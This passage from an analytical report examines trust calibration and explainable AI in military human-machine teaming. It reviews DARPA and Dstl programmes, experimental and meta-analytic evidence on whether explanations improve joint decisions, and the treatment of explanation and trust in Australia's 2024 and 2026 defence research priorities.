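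AI agents later flew the X-62A, a modified fighter, with a human pilot in the cockpit for safety. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials described the results as impressive but cited national security in declining to give details such as the AI's win/loss ratio. The secrecy may be reasonable, since an adversary would also want this information. However, judging calibration requires measures of both trust and capability. Without a measure of capability, outsiders cannot tell whether pilots who trusted the software were right to do so.

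### Trust when there is no right answer

Calibration is harder to define when experts disagree about the correct decision. DARPA's In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to give trusted people and an algorithm the same difficult scenarios, then compare the algorithm's choices with the range of human ones. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, says the programme focuses on trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. The programme aims to base appropriate trust on an "alignment score", which measures how closely an algorithm's priorities match those of a trusted human.

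In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first measured how each participant made triage decisions in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, including whether they would treat a victim before an attacker, or favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a simulated lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

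Dstl's account doesn't give the results, the number of participants, or how often they delegated. Dstl says the findings "are expected to help answer big questions" about AI and trust and will inform further research.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's US team, reports a separate experiment with data from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Participants gave higher trust ratings to AIs whose decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so this similarity accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. The effect looked stronger when participants had to choose between an AI set to match their priorities and a baseline AI. They chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. This forced choice shows which AI they preferred, but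 not whether they would rather have made the decision themselves.

The British participants also believed they were judging a person, so their answers may not carry over to a system they know is a machine. Lee and See describe a simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators could delegate control of a pump to an automatic controller. Some knew it was a machine, and others thought it was another operator. Trust was more closely related to delegation for those who knew it was a machine. Hiding the AI keeps opinions about AI from distorting a test of whether people prefer a decision-maker who shares their priorities, but it makes the trial a less direct test of trust in AI.

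Agreement with the operator is a poor measure of how much trust a system deserves. A medic who unfairly favours their own unit may trust an AI that does the same. The two may also make the same medical error. Alignment with the operator seems a sensible basis for choosing among systems that differ only in their priorities, but somebody must first establish that those systems are competent. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a contractor's account, reports that the programme's second phase moves to cybersecurity. Outcomes there may be easier to check, although priorities such as confidentiality and availability still conflict.

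### Do handlers need transparency?

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that "trust does not require transparency". He compares people who work with opaque military AI to handlers of combat dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but knows from long experience what it can do and senses when it is likely to misbehave.

Wood follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in dividing trust into four parts: whether something is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. An opaque system can show that it is capable and reliable by succeeding in a great many tests. If it also holds back whenever a target is unclear or civilians are at risk, people can reasonably call it ethical, at least in a loose sense. Only sincerity seems unattainable for such a system. Wood adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds.

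He wants handlers to join a system's development early. They would watch it train, learn what data it uses, and try to trick or break it. They would also decide when to deploy it, take responsibility for what it does, and help engineers investigate its mistakes. Much of this would help with any system. A handler who has spent a week making the crack detector fail would probably have better-calibrated trust than one who has read only its average accuracy.

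Wood acknowledges several differences between dogs and machines. One fault in networked software can spread to many vehicles at once. AI fails because of programming errors, jamming or corrupted training data, not fear or frenzy. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one, even though such robots are used partly to spare soldiers that risk.

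People can trust an opaque system, and their trust can be well calibrated when its next task resembles its tests. Familiarity is not enough when the task is new or the failure is rare. A handler can learn to recognize fear in a dog, but a system with corrupted training data may show no outward sign of the fault until it meets the one situation that triggers it. Even 30 successful missions give the handler little evidence about such a fault. A software update can also change a familiar machine's behavior overnight. Making the handler responsible for the system's mistakes settles who must answer for them, but doesn't help the handler anticipate them.

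Trust is particularly hard to calibrate when a system generates new plans. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, argues that asking whether AI is reliable enough to trust works reasonably well when it classifies objects or summarises information, but less well when it generates plans or recommends actions under uncertainty. A crack detector can build up a record over thousands of similar images, but a plan to recover a vehicle from an unfamiliar harbour before a storm has no record, though the planner may have a good one. An operator who can see that the plan assumes the harbour entrance is open, and knows that it has closed, can reject the plan without deciding how much to trust the planner.

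Wood could answer that human advisers also produce new plans and are just as opaque. But a commander can question an adviser, check the answers against other sources, and consider the adviser's training and career. The comparison therefore supports questioning a machine too, as long as its answers accurately reflect how it produced the plan.

Wood's proposal is less opposed to transparency than the slogan suggests. A handler who knows the training data, has seen the failures and understands the repairs has much of what Lee and See call process information, even if the handler cannot trace any single decision. Wood also accepts that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but warns that they could instead create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. He says only experiments on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle the question.

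## Do explanations help people and machines decide better together?

Researchers have run few of the experiments that Wood wants, but many simpler ones, mostly with students and paid online volunteers. These simpler experiments test the common claim that explanations help people trust a machine appropriately and therefore make better decisions with it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) presents a version of this claim as a causal chain, in which explanations help people and machines adapt to each other, and this adaptation produces shared mental models. Any step in such a chain can fail. For example, people may like an explanation without learning anything from it, or trust a system more without getting more answers right.

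### Better than what?

Suppose an operator working alone classifies 70 of 100 pipeline images correctly, and a crack detector alone gets 80. With the detector's answers and explanations, the operator gets 76. A study that compares that score only with the operator's solo score will show a gain of six points, even though the detector did better alone. If the operator also gets 76 with the answers but no explanations, the explanations did not improve accuracy.

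A fair test therefore needs two comparisons. It should compare the team with the better of the person alone and the machine alone, and compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the term "complementary performance" for a team that beats both of its members working alone. They looked for it in earlier studies of explanations and found results like these:

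| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all three, the AI helped the person and the person held back the AI.

A human-machine team that outperforms the person alone is still worthwhile when the machine can't lawfully or ethically decide by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Both points apply to weapons and vehicles. A crew that lowers average accuracy by a percentage point but stops one attack on a friendly aircraft is probably worth keeping.

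### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA funded a large test of the claim. The agency formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by people who ran the programme (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha specify that users should trust the systems appropriately, which is harder to achieve than increasing trust.

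DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes two test problems: intelligence analysis, in which software classifies information, and autonomous systems, in which software learns by trial and error how to act in simulated missions.

The programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom some 10,800 took part unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for an explanation to help. For example, a person who can see at a glance that a pipe has cracked doesn't need an explanation from the detector.

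The total of 12,700 people covers many different systems and tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a single trial of that size. Preference is also weak evidence of usefulness, as the RoboLeader experiments showed. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), the programme researchers who described the combat-game AIs with planted faults, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their situation. If they are right, a good result with one explanation is little evidence that another will help.

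### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance of helping by choosing tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so each could correct the other. Participants either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each group.

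Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the exam, it was a short argument written by the researchers. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned bonuses for high scores.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 percent accurate and the AI alone was 84 percent accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent, which is complementary performance. Those who also saw the main explanation reached 88 percent, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). In the other two tasks, people also did better with the AI's help, and explanations added no significant further gain.

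The confidence score may have left little room for explanations to improve decisions. The AI got 8 of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and 7 of those errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A participant who accepted every AI answer in the more confident half would get 24 right. Judging the other half unaided at 82 percent accuracy would add 20.5, for a total of 44.5 out of 50, or 89 percent. That matches the group's actual score, but it is only a rough account of what participants did, because reviews that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

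Explanations did change people's decisions. On the beer reviews and the exam, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The highlighted words supported the AI's answer, and people found them persuasive whether or not the answer was right.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanation were about 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Explanations are less persuasive when people can plainly see that the answer is wrong, and most people could have judged these reviews correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after a few obvious mistakes, people learned to rely on the AI less.

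The researchers also tried showing the evidence on both sides whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but the team's accuracy did not significantly improve. To improve accuracy, a person who doubts the AI's answer must also find a better one.

One of the researchers selected clear, convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, but these didn't significantly improve accuracy over the phrases chosen by software, so poor writing wasn't the whole problem either. A developer who surveyed users would still have concluded that the explanations worked. Among people judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the hand-picked explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

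The National Academies committee cites research in which explanations increased reliance even when they contained no meaningful information, and observes that using the right professional vocabulary makes an explanation more credible regardless of its content. People may therefore give a drone that uses pilots' vocabulary some of the trust they would give a pilot.

### People who don't read the explanation

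An explanation can also fail because people don't examine it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom analyse each explanation, because doing so takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

To test a remedy, they showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions that identified the right ingredient to remove 75 percent of the time. Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which required them to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

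The table gives the results for the first part of the task, which was finding the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

In the second row, people who would have been right about half the time by themselves were right only 8 percent of the time when the AI explained a wrong answer. The AI made its errors by failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have noticed that, say, the rice was missing.

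The thinking-first designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but they didn't raise overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw the explanation at once were right about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for those who had to think first, as calculated from the rounded averages. Some people who had to think first seem to have rejected good advice as well as bad.

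Both kinds of team did much worse than the AI would have alone. They found the right ingredient in 56 or 57 percent of the meals, while a participant who copied the AI every time would have found it in 75 percent. The experiment is good evidence about how to present an explained recommendation. But because no group saw the suggestions without explanations, it can't show whether the explanations made people's decisions better or worse than a bare recommendation would have.

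People who rated the AI as more trustworthy tended to do worse when it was wrong. They also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best. Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. The difference was clearest when participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. The two groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent.

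### What the pooled results show

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its task, so Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

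Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into both.

The result doesn't fully support that advice. Most of the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. An average effect close to zero could also result from some explanations helping and others misleading, as happened in Bansal's experiment. The analysis does rule out the claim that adding an explanation to a recommendation reliably improves the decision.

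Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the team fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which two tasks used the same interface and the AI was 73 percent accurate on both. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People who know the task well are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

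Nearly all of these experiments were run before language models were widely used as advisers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint from October, covers generative AI. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers and overlaps very little with the earlier set. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
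| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | No significant difference | Larger gain over person alone |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the larger deficit in the newer estimate isn't evidence that teams have got worse. That deficit also shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI performed alone, so most researchers still don't collect the data needed to tell whether the person should have been involved.

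The result for explanations (p = 0.002) is the most favourable in this literature, but it deserves some caution. It comes from the easier comparison, with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory, did not correct for the number of features they tested, and warn that those features overlap. A language model that gives explanations may also be a better model, or the task may be one, such as learning to write code, where the explanation provides much of the help. The analysis also pools speed, accuracy and creative quality, whereas the underwater operator has to decide whether to approve a route.

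The pipeline could also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent agreed with 83 percent of the full-text decisions about which papers to include. Its disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. The agent found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30 papers, but Vaccaro and colleagues say larger independent checks are needed.

Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons in 2026. Only three experiments in the 2024 set had assigned each a separate part of the task in advance, too few to show an effect. One such division would leave clear water to the crack detector and murky water to the operator.

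### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations have a better chance of working when they save the operator effort. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, accepting a wrong answer costs *L*, and checking it costs *c*. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong route would waste 60 minutes and the vehicle is wrong one time in ten. Accepting its route unchecked then wastes 6 minutes on average. If working out the route independently takes 10 minutes, a busy operator will reasonably accept the vehicle's answer. But if the vehicle reports that a current makes the short route slower, and the operator can confirm this in one minute with a tide table, checking is worthwhile.

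The highlights in Bansal's beer reviews could save little time. People took around 17 seconds to judge a review, and they had to read the rest of it to make sure that the highlighted words were representative. A crack detector that marks the suspected crack on a large image saves much more time, because the operator can look at one spot and skip the rest.

In an invented example, a detector labels 40 images "crack", of which 14 are false alarms, and 60 images "no crack", of which 6 contain cracks it missed. It is right on 80 of the 100 images. The operator has 40 minutes to inspect images. A whole image takes two minutes, and a marked spot takes 30 seconds.

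| | False alarms caught, of 14 | Missed cracks caught, of 6 | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 7 | 0 | 87 |
| Marks, operator judges each spot correctly | 14 | 1 | 95 |
| Marks, but half the false alarms look convincing | 7 | 1 | 88 |

Without marks, the operator has time to check 20 of the 40 "crack" images and catches half the false alarms. With marks, checking all 40 takes 20 minutes, which leaves time to inspect 10 of the other images in full and find one missed crack on average. But if the marks lead the operator to accept half of the false alarms, nearly all of the benefit disappears, even though checking is four times as fast.

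The marks also don't help people check the 60 images labelled "no crack", because the detector found nothing to mark in them. Finding something the machine missed still takes as long as it would without an explanation, which may be why so few of Buçinca's participants noticed the missing ingredient. Missed cracks are probably the more serious errors for safety. A designer could help people find them by showing which parts of the image were too unclear for the detector to assess reliably.

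Explanations are most likely to improve decisions by making the machine's advice easier to check when the task is slow to do from scratch, the explanation makes a specific claim, and the operator can test that claim against something other than the machine. It also matters that the explanation is faithful, because confirming a reason that played no part in the machine's choice proves little. Mercado's vehicle-management experiment met most of these conditions, because participants could check the agent's reasons against intelligence reports. They chose better when given the reasons than when given the recommendation alone, and better than the agent did by itself, but the experiment had no group choosing plans without the agent.

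### Simulated firefighting

A firefighter working with a robot does more than accept or reject answers. In May 2025, the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord in the Netherlands used its remote-controlled robot for the first time, at a large shop fire. The robot fought the fire from outside, then entered areas where hazardous substances made it too dangerous to send people. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, uses this case to explain that the brigade wants a more autonomous robot because steering by camera is difficult in smoke and adds to an already heavy workload.

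Verhagen's experiments in simulated environments are the closest of these studies to safety-critical teamwork. They varied how much the person and the agent depended on each other, from tasks where each could do a separate share of the work without interacting to tasks where they had to act together, such as moving an obstacle that neither could move alone. The effects of explanations on teamwork changed with the level of dependence. Verhagen also found early evidence that acting jointly helped people calibrate their trust more accurately, perhaps because they could see firsthand how well the agent performed.

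This could explain some of the disagreement between studies. In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, an AI advised a person, who then made the final decision. That is only one form of dependence. An explanation that adds little to advice about a beer review might still help two partners coordinate.

In another experiment, a person and an agent divided morally sensitive decisions during a simulated rescue. People preferred to be more involved than a highly autonomous agent allowed, and they took more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. That is a benefit if a commander must answer for the outcome, but it doesn't show that people made better decisions, because someone can feel fully responsible for a bad one.

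Verhagen then built a system for a real robot, which proposes its next destination, explains why and drives there by itself. Participants used it in person, and non-experts and experts in the field also judged it from videos. Videos are useful for getting experts' opinions, but they don't put viewers under pressure. The limitations Verhagen lists include the realism of the thesis's experiments and their focus on one person with one agent. At a fire, the person watching the robot also has to deal with a commander, colleagues inside the building and a radio. Verhagen calls for more training, refinement and software work.

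### From online volunteers to trained crews

Verhagen cites an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of explainable AI studies use human participants to test whether explanations work. Those participants are often laypeople. In a 2025 position paper, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues add that most test environments for human-machine teams, which range from flat grids to virtual reality, have been used only once or twice. When two studies get different results, it is therefore hard to tell whether the explanations or the test environments caused the difference.

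Trained crews differ from online study participants in some ways that make explanations more useful to them and others that make explanations less useful. Buçinca's participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and some probably wanted to finish quickly. A crew has better reasons to read an explanation and knows enough to dispute it. If people who are better than the machine benefit most from working with it, results from online participants could understate how much explanations help experts. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

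Experts work quickly by relying on patterns and shortcuts, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that these sometimes mislead them. Experts may also have been trained to trust the software, as the Army trained its Patriot crews to do.

The thinking-first designs are harder to use under time pressure. A 30-second wait would have used up half of the minute the Patriot crew had, and in Tempe there was no time for one. Asking a person to decide first is more practical when a vehicle proposes a route and waits for approval. In faster tasks, crews have to do this thinking in training, where they can learn which of the machine's answers to question.

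The AI in these experiments was also wrong much more often than would be acceptable in a fielded weapon or vehicle. It failed on 16 percent of the beer reviews, 25 percent of the meals and 35 percent of the exam questions. Bansal's participants saw eight wrong answers in a session of about 13 minutes and learned the correct answer each time. A crew may go months without seeing a fault, or may never find out about one that occurred. By the rule above, if a machine is wrong once in 1,000 times, a one-minute check is worthwhile only when preventing a mistake is worth more than 1,000 minutes. In a safety-critical task it often is, but after hundreds of correct answers the crew will feel that checking is pointless.

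So crews probably also tend to accept a well-explained wrong answer, because their training and a long run of good results both encourage it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and even the direction of the overall result could change for a crew that has its own sources of information and time to consult them.

A realistic trial would be expensive. If each crew handled 200 cases a day in a simulator for five days, and the machine erred once in 1,000 cases, each crew would see one error on average. Testing explained and unexplained advice on 100 errors each would take 200 crews for a week. Researchers can make the trial affordable by planting errors more often, but the crews will then learn to expect them.

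## How do national defence research priorities treat explanation and trust?

A trial with hundreds of trained crews would probably need a defence ministry to pay for it. Ministries publish lists of research priorities to tell universities and companies what work they want, and some of these lists include explanation and trust. These entries are easy to overstate. For example, a grant applicant may write that explanation is a prerequisite for putting autonomous systems into service when the ministry has only listed it as a research topic.

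One way to classify a statement is by what would happen to a vehicle that can't explain its choice of route. If the statement sets a research aim, the vehicle faces no restriction, though someone may receive funding to improve it. If it sets a condition of funding, the developer loses the funding or never receives it. If it sets a condition of use, the vehicle can't be deployed.

### Australia's 2024 priorities

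The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Priorities* (2024) covers six areas: hypersonics, directed energy, trusted autonomous systems, quantum technologies, information warfare and long-range fires. It mentions explanation once, in the key areas of focus for trusted autonomous systems: resilience, robustness, reliability, "ability to learn and explain courses of action", verification and validation, and interoperability with allies.

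The department doesn't specify who should receive the explanation, or when. A commander approving a plan, an operator watching a vehicle carry it out and an engineer reading the log afterwards need different explanations. The recipient might be a machine, since the section covers communication between machines. The department also doesn't ask for faithful explanations, so a developer could claim to have met the aim with plausible text that had nothing to do with the vehicle's choice.

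Learning can also conflict with explanation, because a vehicle that keeps learning in service can make its earlier explanations out of date. Pairing the two abilities makes sense in a list of research problems, since the combination is hard and useful. Requiring both would be a poor acceptance test, because a vehicle with fixed rules and excellent explanations would fail the learning half.

### Explanation with "minimal human supervision"

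In the same section, the department asks for systems that work reliably and accurately, "at the speed of relevance, with minimal human supervision". This seems at odds with wanting them to explain themselves, because someone must have time to read an explanation. However, the department still expects some supervision, as a few lines earlier it describes these systems as capable of "rapid, supervised decision-making".

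Suppose an operator supervises underwater vehicles that each change plans four times an hour, and needs three minutes to read and check each explanation. Each vehicle then takes up 12 minutes an hour, so five vehicles fill the operator's time. With 20 vehicles, the operator can check only 20 of the 80 changes made each hour. Better explanations would help, but somebody also has to decide which quarter of the changes the operator sees. A vehicle could report only the changes that threaten a deadline or approach a limit, but it would need some representation of the operator's priorities to do this well.

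Unreliable communications make live explanation even harder. The department wants systems that can operate when an enemy has degraded or cut their links. A vehicle with no link can't explain anything until it returns, when its explanation can be used in the after-action review. So the two aims are compatible if "explain" includes briefings and logs, but much less so if it means answering questions during the mission.

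The department's own example of trusted autonomy is its support for two such vehicles, Ghost Shark (an extra-large autonomous underwater vehicle) and Speartooth (a large uncrewed one). It is working with the United States and Britain on the acoustic communications and the command and control that such vehicles need to operate together. The department describes this work as interoperability, but better acoustic links would also make explanations easier to send.

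### What the 2024 text would do to a vehicle that can't explain itself

Most of the section on autonomous systems describes research aims, even where the department writes that it "will" do something. The table classifies the statements most relevant to explanation, trust and teamwork.

| What the department says | Kind of statement | Effect on a vehicle that can't explain its route |
|---|---|---|
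| Focus on the ability to learn and explain courses of action | Research aim | None |
| Systems should need minimal human supervision | Research aim | None |
| Adopt concepts to optimise teaming between people and machines | Research aim | None |
| Ensure consistent behaviour under variable conditions | Research aim | None |
| Prioritise systems that work in contested environments, are cost-effective to develop and need little logistical support | Closest to a condition of funding | None; explanation isn't a criterion |
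| Promote the certification of AI tool chains and software | Research aim | None |
| Verify and validate AI models for controllers and autonomous devices | Closest to a condition of use | None, unless the tests include explanation |

The statement about priorities in the fifth row matters most to a developer deciding where to spend money. Suppose two companies offer underwater vehicles with the same range, crew and ability to work without a link. One costs $4 million to develop, and the other costs $5 million because it records the routes it considered and can rerun its decisions for an engineer. The cheaper vehicle does better on the three published criteria. An assessor could still prefer the other because explanation is a focus area, but the text does not require this.

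Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. The department promises both for AI models but doesn't state a pass mark or what would happen to a model that failed. If a vehicle's specification included a test of whether operators could predict its behaviour, verification would make mutual understanding close to a requirement. If the specification covered only navigation accuracy, the vehicle could pass even if its operators didn't understand its behaviour.

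Shared mental models and trust calibration do not appear in the document. The closest aims are those for teaming and consistent behaviour. Consistent behaviour deserves more attention than it gets from advocates of explanation, because an operator can learn to predict a consistent machine without an explanation.

The gap is wider outside the section on autonomy, because the department doesn't ask for explanation at all in its passages on targeting. Under information warfare, it wants automated tools that identify, fix and track targets using several sources of information. Under directed energy, it plans to use AI to improve tracking and targeting, and under long-range fires it wants precise targeting technologies that suit different sensors. Yet a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how weak the evidence for a target is at least as much as an operator needs to know why a submarine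 turned left. A research priority that covered only autonomous vehicles would not have helped the Patriot crew in 2003.

In the 2024 text, Australia asks for explainability only in autonomous systems, and a researcher who cites it as evidence that the country wants explainable military AI should mention that limit. A short priorities document can't repeat every requirement in every section, though, and the department may well handle targeting through separate rules.

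### What Australian defence scientists mean by trust

Australian defence scientists had raised the problem of trust before the 2024 heading used the word "trusted". In the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Where next for autonomy research?* (2020), the department's scientists said the autonomous systems then available weren't smart enough, weren't robust and weren't trusted by operators. Robert Hunjet, one of the scientists, said the Australian forces had not yet fielded true autonomy. He didn't count remotely controlled tanks or drones because they made no decisions of their own.

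The group called trust "critical to the technology's uptake", a prediction about whether people will use the machines. Both this claim and DARPA's aim of increasing pilots' trust treat distrust as the obstacle. A programme that measured success by uptake could therefore count over-reliance as a good result.

Explanation was one of several ways the group hoped to build trust. Its researchers were working on AI that would explain its decisions in more or less detail depending on the operator's cognitive load (how much mental work the operator was already doing). Such an AI needs a model of the operator as well as a way to report its own reasons. This brief 2020 news item comes closest of all the Australian documents to describing bidirectional understanding, although it doesn't use the term.

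The idea is sensible, but an error in the machine's estimate of the operator could do real damage. Suppose a vehicle wrongly classifies its operator as overloaded and shortens "strong current on short route, reading from one sensor, not confirmed" to "strong current on short route". This removes the caveats that would have prompted the operator to check. A designer could avoid this by letting the vehicle cut background detail but not warnings about weak evidence.

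The group also identified ways to build trust without explanation. People can watch a system perform well repeatedly, and researchers can verify that it works as expected. The scientists saw a problem with using ordinary regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. A learning system may respond differently to identical inputs, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again. They suggested something more like a driving test, with a curriculum, an assessment of competence and room to improve afterwards, which they called "machine education".

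A driving examiner doesn't ask a candidate to explain every turn, and would fail one who drove badly but explained it well. The analogy therefore supports testing performance more than requiring explanations. It also understates the risk with machines. Learning to park doesn't usually make a learner driver worse at roundabouts, but a software update that improves one skill can weaken another. A machine's licence would therefore need to cover a particular version, or a limited range of changes.

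If people can also trust a system because of its performance and verification, explanation isn't strictly necessary for trust, even according to scientists who were researching explanation.

### The 2026 strategy

In August 2026, Australia replaced its defence research priorities with the six in the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026): long-range fires and hypersonic weapons, high-energy lasers, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, artificial intelligence, and undersea warfare. The website EX2 compares the old and new headings and lists autonomous systems as "previously Trusted Autonomy".

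The heading no longer mentions trust, but the new strategy still seeks "sophisticated and trusted autonomy" in decision-making systems and uncrewed devices, according to Information Age's *Australia unveils high tech defence roadmap* (2026). Other parts of the 2024 text also seem to remain, since Information Age mentions the certification of AI tool chains and software, and dual-use systems that process and transmit large amounts of data.

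None of the passages that Information Age quotes mentions explanation or shared mental models. This is weak evidence that the department dropped explanation, because a news article can quote only a small part of an 86-page strategy. The 2024 line about explaining courses of action was eight words long, so a reporter could easily have passed over its successor. The neighbouring lines are still there, but that does not show that this one is.

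The strategy describes a future "crewed-uncrewed integrated force" in which people and autonomous systems contribute "complementary strengths". Using those strengths well requires dividing the work carefully. In the experiments pooled in 2026, teams tended to do better when people and machines each had their own part of the work. A force has a reasonable chance of success if it gives uncrewed vehicles the long, dull patrols and leaves people the judgements they are good at, but a lower chance if a person only approves whatever the machine proposes.

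The new AI heading may matter more for explanation than the renamed one. Information Age reports that the strategy expects the armed forces to be ready to use AI in command and control and in targeting. An AI that recommends courses of action to a commander might now belong under artificial intelligence, while a vehicle that chooses its own route belongs under autonomous systems. Both have to explain a plan to somebody, so it would be sensible to study them together. Separate teams could develop different displays for the same operator, or each assume that the other was handling explanation.

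The strategy can affect what researchers do without being binding. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), Chief Defence Scientist Tanya Monro said the priorities would help partners focus their expertise and investment. Universities that want defence money will notice which words the strategy uses. If explanation is prominent, more people will study it, even though the strategy won't require any vehicle to pass a test. A condition of funding would more likely appear in a call for proposals or a contract.

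### Speed and the minimum viable capability

Australia also wants new equipment sooner. *Australia puts speed ahead of perfection in new defence technology strategy* (Page, 2026) reports that the department may buy systems that deliver the "lowest acceptable level" of the required effect in the time available. The 2024 priorities already included this idea, which the department calls minimum viable capability.

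How this affects explanation depends on how the required effect is defined. If it is "survey 40 kilometres of seabed in a day", a vehicle that does so without explaining anything is acceptable, and a manager in a hurry will postpone the explanation software to a later version. If it also requires an operator who can tell a fault from a position fix, the minimum includes some means of understanding the vehicle. This could be a short briefing and one status line rather than a system for answering questions.

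Early fielding could also improve trust calibration if it exposes operators to the system in stages, and operators could tell engineers which behaviour surprised them. Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of Australia's armed forces, wants rapid experiments in which people "fail fast, learn faster and adapt quickly". Page notes that the strategy draws on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where forces benefited greatly from modifying cheap drones quickly. If a navy spent five years perfecting an explanation system for a vehicle, the vehicle might be obsolete by then.

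But each quick modification can make an operator's mental model out of date. If engineers change a vehicle's software every fortnight and operators retrain every six months, operators could be up to 12 or 13 versions behind. Most updates might not change anything that operators need to predict, and engineers could flag the few that do. Flagging them would take little effort and would be compatible with a policy of rapid modification. A "fail fast" approach is much less suitable in a crowded harbour than on a test range, and without these flags the force may adapt faster than the people who supervise its machines.

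### The United States

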